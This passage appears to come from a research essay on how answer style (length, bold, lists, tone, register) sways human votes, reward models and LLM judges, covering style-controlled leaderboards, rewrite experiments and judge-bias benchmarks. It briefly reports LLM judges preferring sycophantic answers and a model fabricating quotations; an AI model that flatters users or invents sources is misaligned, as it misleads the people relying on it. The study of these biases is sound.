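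By Goodman's definition, the invented quotations that helped detectors recognise Gemini's writing are part of Gemini's style. The definition works for identifying a model, but it's a poor guide to what an evaluator should adjust for, because evaluators shouldn't ignore a model's fabrications in a ranking just because they are characteristic of it.

The literary critic A. C. Bradley (not the Bradley of the rating model) argued in his 1901 lecture *Poetry for Poetry's Sake* that in true poetry you cannot change the words without changing the meaning. As an example, he paraphrased Hamlet's "To be, or not to be" as a stiff remark about the comparative disadvantages of living and dying. He conceded that the two mean the same for a practical purpose, such as a coroner's, but thought the paraphrase completely misrepresents Hamlet at that moment.

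In *Poetry and the Possibility of Paraphrase*, Currie and Frascaroli (2021) accept that no single paraphrase can express everything a poem means. But they doubt that a poem means anything that no paraphrase could express, because whatever one paraphrase leaves out, another can include. Their example is a line by T. S. Eliot about three white leopards under a juniper tree. Readers assume that there are exactly three leopards and that they are not buried in the ground. A paraphrase can state this explicitly, but then the reader starts to wonder why anyone would have thought otherwise.

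Rewriting a chat answer has similar side effects. Cutting a friendly opening from a reply to a worried user removes no information but may make the reply seem cold. Currie and Frascaroli also discuss linguists who think that almost every word takes on a slightly new meaning in use, as when a diner calls an undercooked steak "raw". If those linguists are right, ordinary prose, including a chat model's, can't be perfectly paraphrased either.

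An evaluator can usually manage without one. Bradley's coroner needs only the facts that bear on the death, and someone evaluating repair guides needs only the steps, their order, the tools and the warnings. Two versions that agree on those are equivalent for that purpose, even if one is nicer to read. The evaluator has to list what matters before looking at the scores, or they may be tempted to call a feature style whenever adjusting for it gives a more plausible ranking. This reply is convincing for code, instructions and most factual questions, but much weaker for a poem or a message of condolence, where changing the wording would leave little to hold fixed.

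### Sorting features by task

The same feature can need different treatment in different tasks. *MedArena* (2026), which compares models by clinicians' votes, adjusts for length, headings, lists, bold type and whether an answer has citations. Adjusting for citations is debatable because a citation lets a clinician check a claim about a drug, which is a good reason to prefer the answer. An invented citation is worse than none, but a yes-or-no variable cannot distinguish it from a real one. Code blocks are a clearer case because they keep a program's layout intact and make it easy to copy, but have no obvious use in personal advice. The French votes are consistent with this, since each standard deviation increase in code blocks was associated with 13.1% higher odds of winning on coding requests and no clear difference on advice.

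The table gives a reasonable default for each feature, though an evaluator with a different purpose might well move some of the entries.

| Feature | Mostly style | Helps the reader use the content | Part of the substance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code blocks | Advice, with a tip set in a box | Coding, where the reader will copy a command | Python code, where lost indentation can break the program |
| Numbered lists | Personal reflections | Repairs and recipes | Requests for a ranking |
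| Headings | Answers of a few sentences | Long reference guides | Documents with a required template |
| Bold type | Scattered emphasis in an essay | Safety warnings in instructions | Requests to mark the errors in a text |
| Length | Repetition in a simple factual answer | Worked examples in teaching | Legal answers that must cover exceptions |
| Hedges | Settled facts | – | Diagnoses and forecasts |
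| Citations | Common knowledge | Further reading for a student | Medical claims that the reader needs to check |
| Questions to the user | Stock offers of more help | Quizzes in a lesson | Ambiguous or risky requests |
| Warm tone | Bug fixes | Lessons for a nervous beginner | Condolences |
| Contractions and "you" | Encyclopedia-style facts | Instructions for beginners | Informal letters |

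## Measuring and adjusting for style in human votes

An evaluator who has decided which features to treat as style can add them to the Bradley–Terry model. The prediction for each vote then depends on how the two answers differ in style as well as on the ratings of the models that wrote them:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B + \gamma_1 \Delta_1 + \dots + \gamma_k \Delta_k)}}$$

$\Delta_f$ is answer A's value on feature $f$ minus answer B's, in standard deviations, and the coefficient $\gamma_f$ is the weight of that difference. A logistic regression estimates the ratings and the coefficients together from the votes.

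Coefficients are easier to understand as odds. On the French site Compar:IA, Zilinskas and colleagues found that an answer with one standard deviation more bold type than its rival had 19.0% higher odds of winning, after they adjusted for other formatting. The corresponding coefficient is $\ln 1.19 \approx 0.174$. Between models with equal ratings, the extra bold type raises the chance of winning from 50% to 54.3%. For a model that would otherwise win 75% of the time, the odds rise from 3 to 3.57 and the chance of winning rises to 78.1%.

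Studies vary in how they measure the difference. Li and colleagues divide it by the sum of the two values, $(f_A - f_B)/(f_A + f_B)$, before standardising. On this measure, answers of 500 and 520 tokens (words or parts of words) differ by about 0.02, and answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 0.33. Zilinskas and colleagues use the plain difference, which is 20 tokens in both cases, so the two studies' coefficients aren't comparable.

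The regression can separate a model's rating from its style only because the style varies from answer to answer. Suppose Model A always used ten bold passages and Model B always used two. The difference would be eight in every vote between them, and the votes could not show whether A won because of its bold type or its content. The coefficient therefore comes largely from answers in which models depart from their usual style, but the adjustment applies it to the usual styles themselves. If $\bar{s}_m$ is model $m$'s average use of a feature, then roughly

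$$r_m^{\text{raw}} \approx r_m^{\text{adjusted}} + \gamma\, \bar{s}_m$$

On Compar:IA, the correlation between a model's average formatting and its change in rating was −0.98, so the adjustment works almost exactly like this. It assumes that voters respond to habitual formatting as they do to occasional formatting. That may be wrong, since a model that uses a list only when it suits the question could gain more from it than a model that uses lists everywhere.

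### Style control on Arena

LMSYS (2024), the research group behind Chatbot Arena, announced style control for its leaderboard on 28 August 2024. The group adjusted scores for answer length and the numbers of headings, bold passages and lists. Length had by far the largest coefficient. After the adjustment, GPT-4o mini and Grok 2 mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. The group warned that length might be a proxy for something else, such as step-by-step reasoning, which may make an answer both longer and better.

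In 2025 Arena, as the site is now known, tried also adjusting for the number of emoji and the tone of the answer, which Gemini 2.0 Flash labelled on a five-point scale from very negative to very positive. Grok 3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell, and Claude 3.7 rose. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones, 54% of the time, probably because some users ask a model to insult them. In those conversations the harsh tone is part of the request, so it belongs to the substance. Adjusting for positive tone has a similar problem, since it removes some of the reward for appropriate encouragement as well as for flattery.

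Style control has been the leaderboard's default view since May 2025 (Huang, Wang and colleagues, *RSI Arena*, 2026). But the leaderboard for models with web search returned to the ordinary Bradley–Terry model in August 2025 because style had different effects there, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*. For ordinary chat, LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* describes the style coefficients as fairly stable over time.

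The same method can correct for things other than style. In March 2026 Arena began turning some one-model chats into comparisons partway through. Voters in these comparisons favoured the answer on the left, and models from the same company as the original chat model had an advantage. Arena added a term for each bias to the rating model.

### Formatting and vocabulary on Compar:IA

The September 2026 study by Zilinskas and colleagues is the most detailed public analysis of style in votes. It starts from 137,293 votes with a clear winner and rates 116 models. The table shows how the odds of winning change when each feature increases by one standard deviation. All the estimates come from regressions that include a term for each model.

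| Feature | Alone | With the other formatting | With length and language too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold passages | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headings | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| List items | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% |
| Emoji | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% |
| Code blocks | +4.8% | +0.8% | +2.4% |
| Length | – | – | +8.3% |
| Lexical diversity | – | – | +16.8% |

The last column uses only the 127,092 votes for which every measurement was available. On those votes, the formatting-only estimate for bold was 20.4%, so the drop to 11.0% comes from the added features rather than the smaller sample.

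The estimates shrink because the features tend to occur together. If two standardised features have a correlation of $\rho$, a regression that includes only the first gives it a coefficient of about

$$\gamma_1 + \rho\,\gamma_2$$

Suppose bold type and headings each add 0.10 to the log-odds and have a correlation of 0.6. If a regression includes only one of them, that feature will appear to add 0.16. Including both fixes this, but the regression can only adjust for features that someone has measured. If answers with bold type also tend to be more complete, the coefficient for bold still includes part of the effect of completeness. The estimate of 11.0% may well fall further when someone finds a way to measure completeness.

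Stable differences between models explain much of the raw pattern, because models that win often also tend to use more bold type and more varied words, whatever the reason. Without terms for the models, the full set of features gives estimates of 29.1% for bold and 32.3% for lexical diversity.

Lexical diversity here is the moving-average type-token ratio, which had almost no correlation with length (0.05), so the overlap affects its estimate less. The effect also remained when Zilinskas and colleagues changed the measure. It was 11.7% without function words such as "the", and 13.3% without capitalised words, a rough way to exclude names. But voters may be responding to substance, such as specific examples, rather than to varied vocabulary itself. An answer that gives specific examples uses more different words than one that repeats a general point.

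Length mattered more among shorter answers, and lexical diversity mattered more among longer ones. Among shorter answers, a one standard deviation increase in length went with 44.6% higher odds, compared with 4.5% for lexical diversity. Among longer answers, the figures were 6.3% for length and 16.5% for lexical diversity. This makes sense if very short answers often leave something out while long ones have usually covered the basics. A single coefficient for length averages over both cases, so it probably corrects too little for short answers and too much for long ones.

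The extra features hardly improved the predictions. A regression with formatting picked the winner in 63.5% of the votes used to fit it. Adding length raised this to 63.7%, and adding the language features raised it to 64.2%. The gain could be even smaller on new votes.

Yet the full adjustment moved 36 of the 116 models by ten or more places. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b fell 48 places, and GPT-5.3 rose 43. A small effect on each vote can change a ranking because a model's stylistic habits recur from vote to vote. An 11% change in odds equals about 18 points on the usual rating scale, where a 400-point gap corresponds to tenfold odds. If 116 ratings were spread evenly over 400 points, 18 points would be about five places, and a model that also had unusual headings, length and vocabulary could move much further.

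### When the conversation continues

Voters on Compar:IA can ask follow-up questions before they choose, and 11.3% of the votes came after at least two user turns. Bold type mattered much less in those votes. In the formatting-only analysis, one standard deviation more bold was associated with 30.1% higher odds of winning after a single turn and 7.4% higher odds after two or more. When the analysis also included length and language, these increases were 15.8% and 3.1%. The increase associated with lexical diversity fell only from 16.2% to 13.7%, a difference that could be due to chance.

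Zilinskas and colleagues suggest that bold type and headings help voters most when they have little other information. After several turns, voters have also seen whether a model follows instructions and accepts corrections. But users choose whether to continue, and those who do may have harder questions or may have found the first answers hard to tell apart.

The counting method may also contribute. The researchers added up the bold passages from all turns, so a difference of ten passages could be five in each of two answers or two in each of five, where it is less noticeable. Lexical diversity is an average, so it doesn't have this problem. The counting method can't be the whole explanation, because the estimate for lists barely fell and the one for emoji rose. Repeating the analysis with formatting counted per turn would show how much of the fall in bold remains.

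The estimate for bold was positive in all 14 subject areas, from 15.0% for education to 63.7% for politics and government. By type of task, it was highest for advice (38.9%) and summaries (34.7%). Translation was the only task with a negative estimate (−11.8%), although its interval included zero. A translator seldom has reason to add emphasis, so a voter might reasonably see it as an error.

### Adjusted rankings and capability benchmarks

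Compar:IA shows style-controlled ratings by default. In July 2026, turning the control on moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to 1st and Mistral Medium from 2nd to 28th. Many people would find the adjusted order more believable, which doesn't validate it because their expectations come from other rankings.

Zilinskas and colleagues therefore checked whether adjustment brought the rankings closer to benchmarks that do not use votes. They mainly compared the rankings with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The table gives rank correlations, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

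| Benchmark | Models | Raw ranking | Adjusted for formatting | Fully adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 38 | 0.717 | 0.703 | 0.635 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 32 | 0.753 | 0.741 | 0.664 |
| LiveBench (mixed tasks) | 17 | 0.419 | 0.277 | 0.358 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 13 | 0.699 | 0.655 | 0.534 |
| SciCode (scientific coding) | 12 | 0.413 | 0.399 | 0.336 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | 10 | 0.537 | 0.488 | 0.303 |
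| Aider Polyglot (coding) | 10 | 0.382 | 0.345 | 0.539 |

Adjusting for formatting lowered the correlation with all seven benchmarks, and the full adjustment lowered six of the seven correlations. The interval for every change included zero. The benchmarks test many of the same models and overlap in what they measure, so seven drops out of seven are much weaker evidence than they would be if the benchmarks were independent. In that case, all seven would drop by chance less than 1% of the time. The comparison with the Epoch index leaves out GPT-5.3 and Mistral Medium, two of the models that moved most.

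In these results, style control did not turn votes into a measure of capability. One likely reason is over-adjustment, since models with higher raw ratings also used more formatting (a correlation of 0.60), and some of that formatting may have come with better answers. The adjustment may also have removed a real bias, and capability benchmarks may be a poor way to detect that. Few visitors to a French chat site ask for research mathematics, and a model that excels at it can still give poor advice about a lease.

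The adjusted ranking agreed slightly better with Arena's rankings, by 0.008 to 0.072, but the intervals around those gains also included zero. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing both rankings, which seems right. If a model's position differs greatly between the two, readers can see that it depends heavily on style, even if nobody knows which position is fairer.

### Conference visitors and clinicians

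Huang and colleagues report an experiment in which ten AI agents each post-trained the same NVIDIA base model, and people at a conference and online voted on the resulting models. The agents then received the votes on their own models and trained them further before a second round of voting. In both rounds, people also voted on NVIDIA's own chat version of the base model.

The *MedArena* study used 1,571 preferences from clinicians who had asked their own medical questions. Both studies divide each difference by the sum of the two values, as Li and colleagues do, which allows a rough comparison of the coefficients. An asterisk marks a 95% interval that excludes zero. The Arena column has no intervals.

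| Feature | Arena, 2024 | RSI Arena, round 1 | RSI Arena, round 2 | MedArena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | 0.169 | 0.394* | 0.118 |
| Lists | 0.031 | 0.294* | 0.222* | −0.399* |
| Headings | 0.024 | −0.007 | 0.117 | 0.085 |
| Bold | 0.019 | 0.223* | −0.007 | 0.631* |

At equal ratings, a coefficient of 0.249 means that an answer one standard deviation longer has a 56% chance of winning, and 0.631 means that an answer with one standard deviation more bold type has a 65% chance. The differences between the two RSI Arena rounds may be due to chance, because the intervals overlap. The differences between sites are less likely to be due to chance. An evaluator who used Arena's coefficients for a medical site would adjust far too little for bold type, so it is better to estimate the coefficients separately for each group of voters.

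The raw share of votes won by longer answers is a poor estimate of length bias. In the first RSI Arena round, the longer answer won 72% of the decisive votes, but the interval for the length coefficient included zero. Both can be true because longer answers also had more lists and often came from better models. MedArena shows the same pattern on a smaller scale. The answers clinicians preferred had a median of 4,386 characters, compared with 3,804 for the others, but length was not significant after adjusting for the other features.

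The coefficients for bold and lists in MedArena have surprisingly opposite signs, which may be a result of the counting rules. The researchers counted a list item wherever an asterisk or hyphen came before a space. Bold text in Markdown ends with two asterisks, so a bold phrase in the middle of a sentence would also count as a list item. If the program followed this rule literally, the list count included much of the bold text, and the negative coefficient for lists may partly correct for counting that text twice. The rule also misses numbered lists. I would not conclude from these figures that clinicians dislike lists.

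Adjusting for style made little difference to the clinicians' ranking, where ratings with and without the adjustment had a correlation of 0.96. It mattered more in RSI Arena. NVIDIA's version led the best of the agents' models by 1,182 to 1,161 in the first round, but with style control the two were almost level, at 1,094 and 1,095. After the second round, Huang and colleagues ran extra comparisons between the leading models. NVIDIA's version won 39 of its 65 votes against the same model and lost 18, although their style-controlled ratings were again almost level. People choosing between the two models as they are would probably still prefer NVIDIA's.

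The results from the agent running on DeepSeek's model test how well the adjustment handles length. The agent's first model gave short answers, with a median of 61 tokens, and came last even with style control, 207 points behind NVIDIA's. After further training, the median rose to 508 tokens and the gap fell to 35 points. If the adjustment had removed every effect of length, longer answers alone could not have narrowed the gap. Either the training also improved the content, or one coefficient was too crude for answers that short. Both are likely, since a 61-token answer is often too short to include what the user needs.

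Style control did not improve agreement with benchmarks here either. The rank correlation between the ten models' benchmark progress and their ratings was 0.73 without style control and 0.72 with it.

### Differences between individual voters

All these coefficients are averages over people, so the preferences of voters who like headings and those who hate them could cancel out and leave a coefficient near zero. In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) ranked models separately for 115 Chatbot Arena users who had each voted at least 25 times. With the Bradley–Terry model, the average correlation between a personal ranking and the overall one was only 0.04. They conclude that the overall ranking fails most users.

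I doubt that the data support such a strong conclusion. The users averaged 59 queries each, and the ratings covered 20 models, so a typical model appeared in about six of a user's votes. A win rate from six votes has a standard error of about 20 percentage points, enough to scramble a ranking even if everyone had the same taste. The same votes gave an average correlation of 0.43 when the ratings were computed with Elo, which starts every model at the same rating and changes it a little after each result. This dampens the effect of lucky wins and losses, whereas the Bradley–Terry model without a penalty gives an infinite rating to a model that wins all of its few votes. The large gap between the two methods suggests that much of the apparent disagreement is noise.

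Individual preferences for style would be just as hard to measure. For a single standardised feature and evenly matched answers, the standard error of a coefficient from $n$ votes is about

$$\text{SE}(\gamma) \approx \frac{2}{\sqrt{n}}$$

With 59 votes this is 0.26, larger than the Compar:IA coefficient for bold. Reducing it to 0.05 would take about 1,600 votes from one person. A more practical approach is a multilevel model, in which each person's coefficient is the average plus a personal deviation, and the regression estimates how widely those deviations vary. This could show how much people differ in their taste for bold type without determining what any one of them likes. Compar:IA's data can't support such a model because they have no user identifiers.

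### The 2021 study of register and chatbots

The vote studies count formatting, length and a few properties of vocabulary and sentences, but not Biber's features. The experiment that comes closest to directly linking register and user preference is in *Chatbots language design*, by Chaves, Egbert and colleagues (2021). They hired three professionals from the visitor centre in Flagstaff, Arizona, to answer tourists' questions by text message, producing about 540 question-answer pairs. For contrast, they used tourism conversations from DailyDialog, a collection of dialogues written for English learners.

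On Biber's own tagger, DailyDialog scored 30.5 on the first dimension, which is typical of involved conversation, while the three professionals scored 14.7, 5.7 and −5.0. The researchers then edited the professionals' answers, partly by hand, until most of their feature rates were close to DailyDialog's. For example, they changed "it's still lovely" to "It's cool" in an answer about hiking.

A separate group of 88 people checked the editing and rated the information in the two versions as 87% similar on average. They rated the edited answers as less natural, but the difference was not quite significant ($p = 0.06$). In the main experiment, 178 people saw pairs of answers that they believed came from a chatbot. They chose the answer that was more appropriate, more credible, or would give a better experience. The researchers used the 54 most heavily edited pairs and collected 4,718 usable choices.

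People generally preferred the originals. This fits the theory that a tourist assistant should write in the register of a tourist assistant, but it also fits the simpler explanation that heavy editing makes good answers clumsier. A control group of answers edited just as heavily, but without changing register, would have distinguished between these explanations.

The researchers also used a regression to predict the choices from differences in individual features. It was barely more accurate than always guessing the original, though it was somewhat better at ranking pairs by how likely participants were to choose the other version. The regression's penalty on weak predictors removed every term for individual participants, and the researchers conclude that register matters more than personal taste. But with 27 choices per person, the penalty would have removed all but very strong personal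 preferences.

The paper also seems to misinterpret its coefficients. Each predictor $x$ is the feature's rate in the original minus its rate in the edited version, and the regression predicts the choice of the edited version. A positive coefficient therefore always means that people tended to prefer the version with less of the feature. Chaves and colleagues read it this way for nouns, but reverse the reading for the ten features that editing made more common. For example, they report that people liked first-person pronouns and disliked contractions, when the equation implies the opposite. Unless the analysis differed from its description, the paper has the direction wrong for all ten features.

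The results for features that editing made less common do not have this problem. People favoured answers with fewer nouns and more attributive adjectives (as in "great options"). Both features belong to the informational end of Biber's first dimension, so a preference for adjectives and against nouns would partly cancel out in a dimension score. Chaves and colleagues used the dimension scores only to describe the two collections, and did not test whether the scores predicted people's choices.

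### Putting dimension scores into a vote model

No published study appears to have included Biber's dimension scores in a model of votes between chat models. The data for such a study already exist. LMArena has released 140,000 conversations with votes, and slightly more than half of the site's recent conversations are in English, the language Biber designed his features for.

A researcher would first set aside code and very short answers, count the formatting, and remove it from the text. The next step is to tag both answers in each vote and compute their scores $D_{A,d}$ and $D_{B,d}$ on each dimension $d$. It would be sensible to standardise the features against a large sample of chat answers, so that one unit means a difference that voters actually encounter. The scores then enter the equation alongside length and formatting:

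$$\ln \frac{P(A \succ B)}{P(B \succ A)} = r_A - r_B + \sum_f \gamma_f \Delta_f + \sum_d \delta_d\,(D_{A,d} - D_{B,d})$$

Dimension scores could help with the problem of overlapping features in the existing studies. If two grammatical features have a correlation of 0.9, the standard error of each coefficient is about 2.3 times what it would be if they were unrelated, because $1/\sqrt{1 - 0.9^2} \approx 2.3$. But the standard error of the sum of the two coefficients is only about 3% larger than that of one coefficient for an unrelated feature. The votes can therefore show that people like a group of features even when they can't show which feature in the group people like. A regression on dimension scores estimates this group effect, and five or six coefficients are also easier to interpret than 67.

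This works only if voters respond to the features of a dimension in roughly the same way. The nouns and adjectives in the 2021 experiment suggest that they may not. To check, the researcher could compare how well four regressions predict new votes: one with only the models' ratings, one that adds length and formatting, one that also adds the dimension scores, and one that uses all 67 features instead of the scores. If the 67 features predict much better than the scores, the dimensions leave out something that voters care about. All votes from one conversation should be used either to fit the regressions or to test them, since follow-up answers share a topic and usually a voter.

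The equation above also assumes that more of a dimension is always better or always worse. Register theory predicts something different, that there is a suitable level for each situation. A message of condolence can be too impersonal, and a legal summary can be too chatty. If $t$ is the typical score of good human answers to a certain kind of request, the researcher could replace the difference in scores with a difference in distance from $t$:

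$$-\delta_d\left[(D_{A,d} - t)^2 - (D_{B,d} - t)^2\right]$$

When $\delta_d$ is positive, the answer closer to the suitable level has the advantage. Without a term like this, voters who want involved answers to personal questions and informational answers to factual ones could produce a coefficient of zero, and the researcher would wrongly conclude that register doesn't matter.

With 50,000 votes, the simple formula gives a standard error of 0.009, small enough to detect a change of about 2% in the odds. A bigger problem than sample size is that dimension scores for short answers are very noisy, and noise usually pulls a coefficient towards zero. Dimension scores could then look less important than length or bold type only because a program can count words and asterisks almost perfectly.

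Biber's dimensions also do not address the overlap among length, lists and bold type. If a new factor analysis of chat answers found that bold type, headings and lists form one dimension, that dimension's coefficient would probably be more stable than the three separate coefficients on Compar:IA.

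## Testing judges with rewritten answers

A regression on votes can't separate the effect of style from that of unmeasured differences between the answers. With reward models and LLM judges, a researcher can instead run an experiment by changing the style of an answer, submitting both versions and comparing the verdicts. If the versions differ only in style, any difference in the verdicts beyond the judge's usual inconsistency comes from that change.

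### Rewriting an answer twice

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, start from the comparison that most people would try first. Let $W$ be 1 if an answer has some attribute, such as a cheerful tone, and 0 if it doesn't. The obvious estimate is the average reward of the answers that have it minus the average reward of those that don't:

$$\mathbb{E}[R \mid W = 1] - \mathbb{E}[R \mid W = 0]$$

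If the gloomy answers also contain more typos, this difference includes the effect of the typos. The researcher wants $\mathbb{E}[R(Y(1)) - R(Y(0))]$, where $Y(1)$ and $Y(0)$ are versions of the same answer with and without the attribute.

Reber and colleagues asked GPT-4o to produce the missing version by changing the attribute and nothing else. It usually changed the attribute successfully, but it also corrected nearly every typo it came across. To see how much this mattered, they added typos to film reviews that began with a vowel and left the other reviews alone. A reward model should not care about the first letter of a review. These are the rewards for one of them:

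| Version | Starts with a vowel | Typos | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Yes | Many | −7.6 |
| Rewrite | No | None | −5.6 |
| Rewrite of the rewrite | Yes | None | −5.6 |

Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that starting with a vowel costs 2.0 points. Comparing the two rewrites gives the right answer, zero, because GPT-4o has removed the typos from both. RATE (Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimator) always makes the second comparison. For an answer $y$ that has the attribute, with $\text{Re}(y, w)$ meaning "rewrite $y$ so that $W = w$", the estimate is

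$$\delta = R(\text{Re}(\text{Re}(y, 0), 1)) - R(\text{Re}(y, 0))$$

As Reber and colleagues added more typos, the other two estimates moved away from zero, while RATE's stayed close to it. Rewriting 25,000 reviews twice cost about $60. For several leading reward models, RATE gave much smaller estimates than the simple comparison for the effects of length and complexity, and larger estimates for the effect of sentiment.

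The errors cancel on average if the rewriter's unintended changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite and their effect on the reward adds to the effect of the attribute. The first assumption is doubtful for many features of style. Suppose GPT-4o adds twenty words whenever it adds headings and cuts twenty whenever it removes them. The version with headings is then longer even after two rewrites. If the headings raise the reward by 0.2 points and the extra words raise it by 0.3, RATE's estimate for the headings will be 0.5. RATE cancels the effect of changes that the rewriter makes every time, such as correcting typos, but not the effect of changes that come with the attribute.

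The effect can also depend on which answers the researcher starts from. Adding a list to a one-sentence reply may have a quite different effect from removing the list from a recipe, so the average effects of adding and removing are worth reporting separately.

### Five features and what people think of them

An effect on the reward isn't necessarily a fault, because people may like the feature too. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) therefore compared models with human raters on the same rewritten pairs. It used the RATE procedure to exaggerate five features: length, list structure, jargon, sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and vagueness. Four reward models and three LLM judges compared the answers in each pair. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and the majority decided.

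Let $m_i$ be 1 if the model prefers the exaggerated version in pair $i$ and 0 otherwise, and let $h_i$ be the same for the human majority. The two measures are

$$\text{Skew} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i \qquad\qquad \text{Miscalibration} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} |m_i - h_i|$$

A comparison of the model with people needs to measure both skew and agreement on each pair. If people prefer the flattering version in 50 pairs out of 100 and the model prefers it in the other 50, they have the same skew but disagree about every pair.

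Overall, the models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs. They chose the version with a list 89.5% of the time, but most people also preferred it, and the reward models' miscalibration was only about 15% on lists, compared with above 50% on jargon and vagueness. LLM judges preferred the sycophantic version in roughly 75–85% of pairs, compared with about 50% for people. Some of the disagreement must be noise, since a different three people would sometimes have produced a different majority.

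Bharadwaj and colleagues also measured how strongly the amount of each feature correlated with preferences. The correlation averaged −0.12 for people, a slight dislike, and +0.36 for a reward model, a clear preference. The training data may partly explain the difference. When only one of two answers had a list, annotators chose that answer 65.5% of the time, and for jargon the figure was 54.4%. A reward model could have learned a slight preference like this and exaggerated it.

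To correct the reward models, the researchers took training pairs in which neither answer had the feature and asked GPT-4o to add it to the rejected answer. They then retrained the models to keep preferring the other one. Average miscalibration fell to 32.5%, and scores on a general test of reward models barely changed. The gains were uneven:

| Feature | Change in miscalibration (percentage points) |
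|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.8 |
| Jargon | −17.1 |
| Length | −3.4 |
| Sycophancy | +3.8 |
| Structure | +4.7 |

Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute the two increases to overcorrection. The models' preference for lists had roughly matched people's, but every new example put the list in the losing answer. Retraining on counterexamples therefore makes sense only for features that a model favors more than people do, so it requires comparing the model's preferences with people's first.

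Vagueness, one of the five features, is partly a matter of substance. A vague answer to a scientific question leaves out what the reader wanted to know, so a reward model that prefers it is misjudging substance. The results for vagueness are arguably more worrying than those for length, but they provide little evidence about style.

### The CALM tests on judges of 2024 and 2026

Those LLM judges are now old. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, tested newer ones with CALM, a benchmark of judge biases that Ye and colleagues published in 2025. Each test uses two answers, one of them designated as better. A judge chooses between them before and after a change that should usually make no difference. Some changes rewrite an answer, for instance by padding it or giving it an emotional tone. Others swap the order of the answers, add a fake citation,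 or claim that most people prefer one of them.

The seven LLM judges were GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, which CALM had tested, and five models from 2026. Lukassen and colleagues also tested eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each permitted verdict instead of writing text. These are tempting replacements for LLM judges because they cost about 37 times less.

A judge may change its verdict simply because it receives the same prompt twice. The study therefore measures **excess**, the share of verdicts that change because of the cue beyond those that change on repetition:

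$$E = \text{CR} - \text{RR}$$

RR is the share of verdicts that stay the same after the rewrite, and CR is the share that stay the same when the researchers resend the original prompt. If 26 in 100 verdicts change after the rewrite and 10 in 100 change on repetition, the excess is 0.16. Lukassen and colleagues call the excess a bias only if its whole 95% interval lies above 0.05.

By this measure, the order of the answers now has almost no effect on LLM judges' verdicts. Swapping the answers changed 37 verdicts per 100 beyond chance for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 21 for GPT-4o, but only 1 to 6 for the judges of 2026. For the decision models, it still changed 8 to 24.

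Judges do much worse on rewritten answers. The table shows the percentage of verdicts that favored the better answer. The tone columns cover cheerful, sad, angry and fearful rewrites.

| Judge | Original, tone test | Tone on better answer | Original, padding test | Padding on better answer | Padding on worse answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 87 | 71 | 86 | 95 | 72 |
| GPT-4o | 99 | 38 | 99 | 95 | 97 |
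| GPT-6.1 Sol | 94 | 18 | 94 | 75 | 98 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 97 | 42 | 97 | 85 | 98 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 98 | 38 | 96 | 85 | 97 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 97 | 27 | 97 | 87 | 98 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 99 | 30 | 98 | 81 | 99 |
| Median decision model | 99 | 42 | 99 | 94 | 99 |

CALM padded only the worse answer. The 2026 judges look almost perfect on that test, because they penalize padding and would have rejected that answer anyway. When Lukassen and colleagues padded the better answer, all five judges showed a bias, although the prompt included an instruction to ignore length. GPT-3.5 Turbo, in contrast, favored padding and became more accurate when the better answer was padded. A fair test has to put the cue on each answer in turn and report the results separately, because pooling them hides the size of the effect. For example, GPT-6.1 Sol's accuracy fell by 76 points when the tone was on the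 better answer and hardly changed when it was on the worse one, so its pooled excess was 38 per 100.

These falls in accuracy are less alarming than they sound. In the tone and padding tests, both answers reach the correct result, and GPT-4 Turbo wrote the worse one to be less clear and coherent. When a judge's accuracy falls to 30%, it is choosing correct answers in slang or stilted prose over correct answers in an emotional tone. One of the worse answers, about the price of a pen, addresses the reader as "dude", while an angry rewrite of an arithmetic answer includes a line asking whether everything has to be spelled out. The judge's choice may be reasonable, since many users would prefer the slang to the anger.

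Cheerful rewrites are harder to object to than those in the other three tones, but they still changed 44% of the median 2026 judge's verdicts, compared with 75–80% for the others. The judges probably do overreact to tone, though these tests can't determine by how much. A judge's confidence also does little to predict whether tone will change its verdict. In most tests, the decision models changed only 3% of the verdicts to which they had given a probability above 0.9, but adding a tone to the better answer reversed about half of them.

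### What happens inside the judge

Tone had almost no effect in *Inside the Unfair Judge* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026). The seven judges in that study scored one answer at a time from 1 to 10. For Llama 3.1 8B, a negative tone lowered the average score by 0.07 points, while a note that most reviewers disliked the answer lowered it by 1.56. The tone edits were probably milder than CALM's, since the positive version only added a few neutral, scholarly terms. The scoring format may also matter, because when a judge must choose between two similar answers, a slight bias against one can reverse the verdict even if it is too small to change a whole-number score.

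Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems*, also used single scores and found that padding slightly lowered GPT-4o's average, from 9.12 to 8.78. An incorrect or irrelevant reference lowered it to 3.94. However, they say they kept a rewritten answer only if a GPT-4o judge still gave it at least 9, which is hard to reconcile with an average of 3.94.

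Xu and colleagues went on to look for these reactions in the internal activity of three open models. At each layer, a language model represents the text so far as a long list of numbers, its hidden state. The researchers compared the hidden states for an original answer and its altered version just before the judge gave its score. The typical difference over many pairs is a direction, $v$. They could then add some amount $\alpha$ of that direction while the judge was reading a different answer:

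$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

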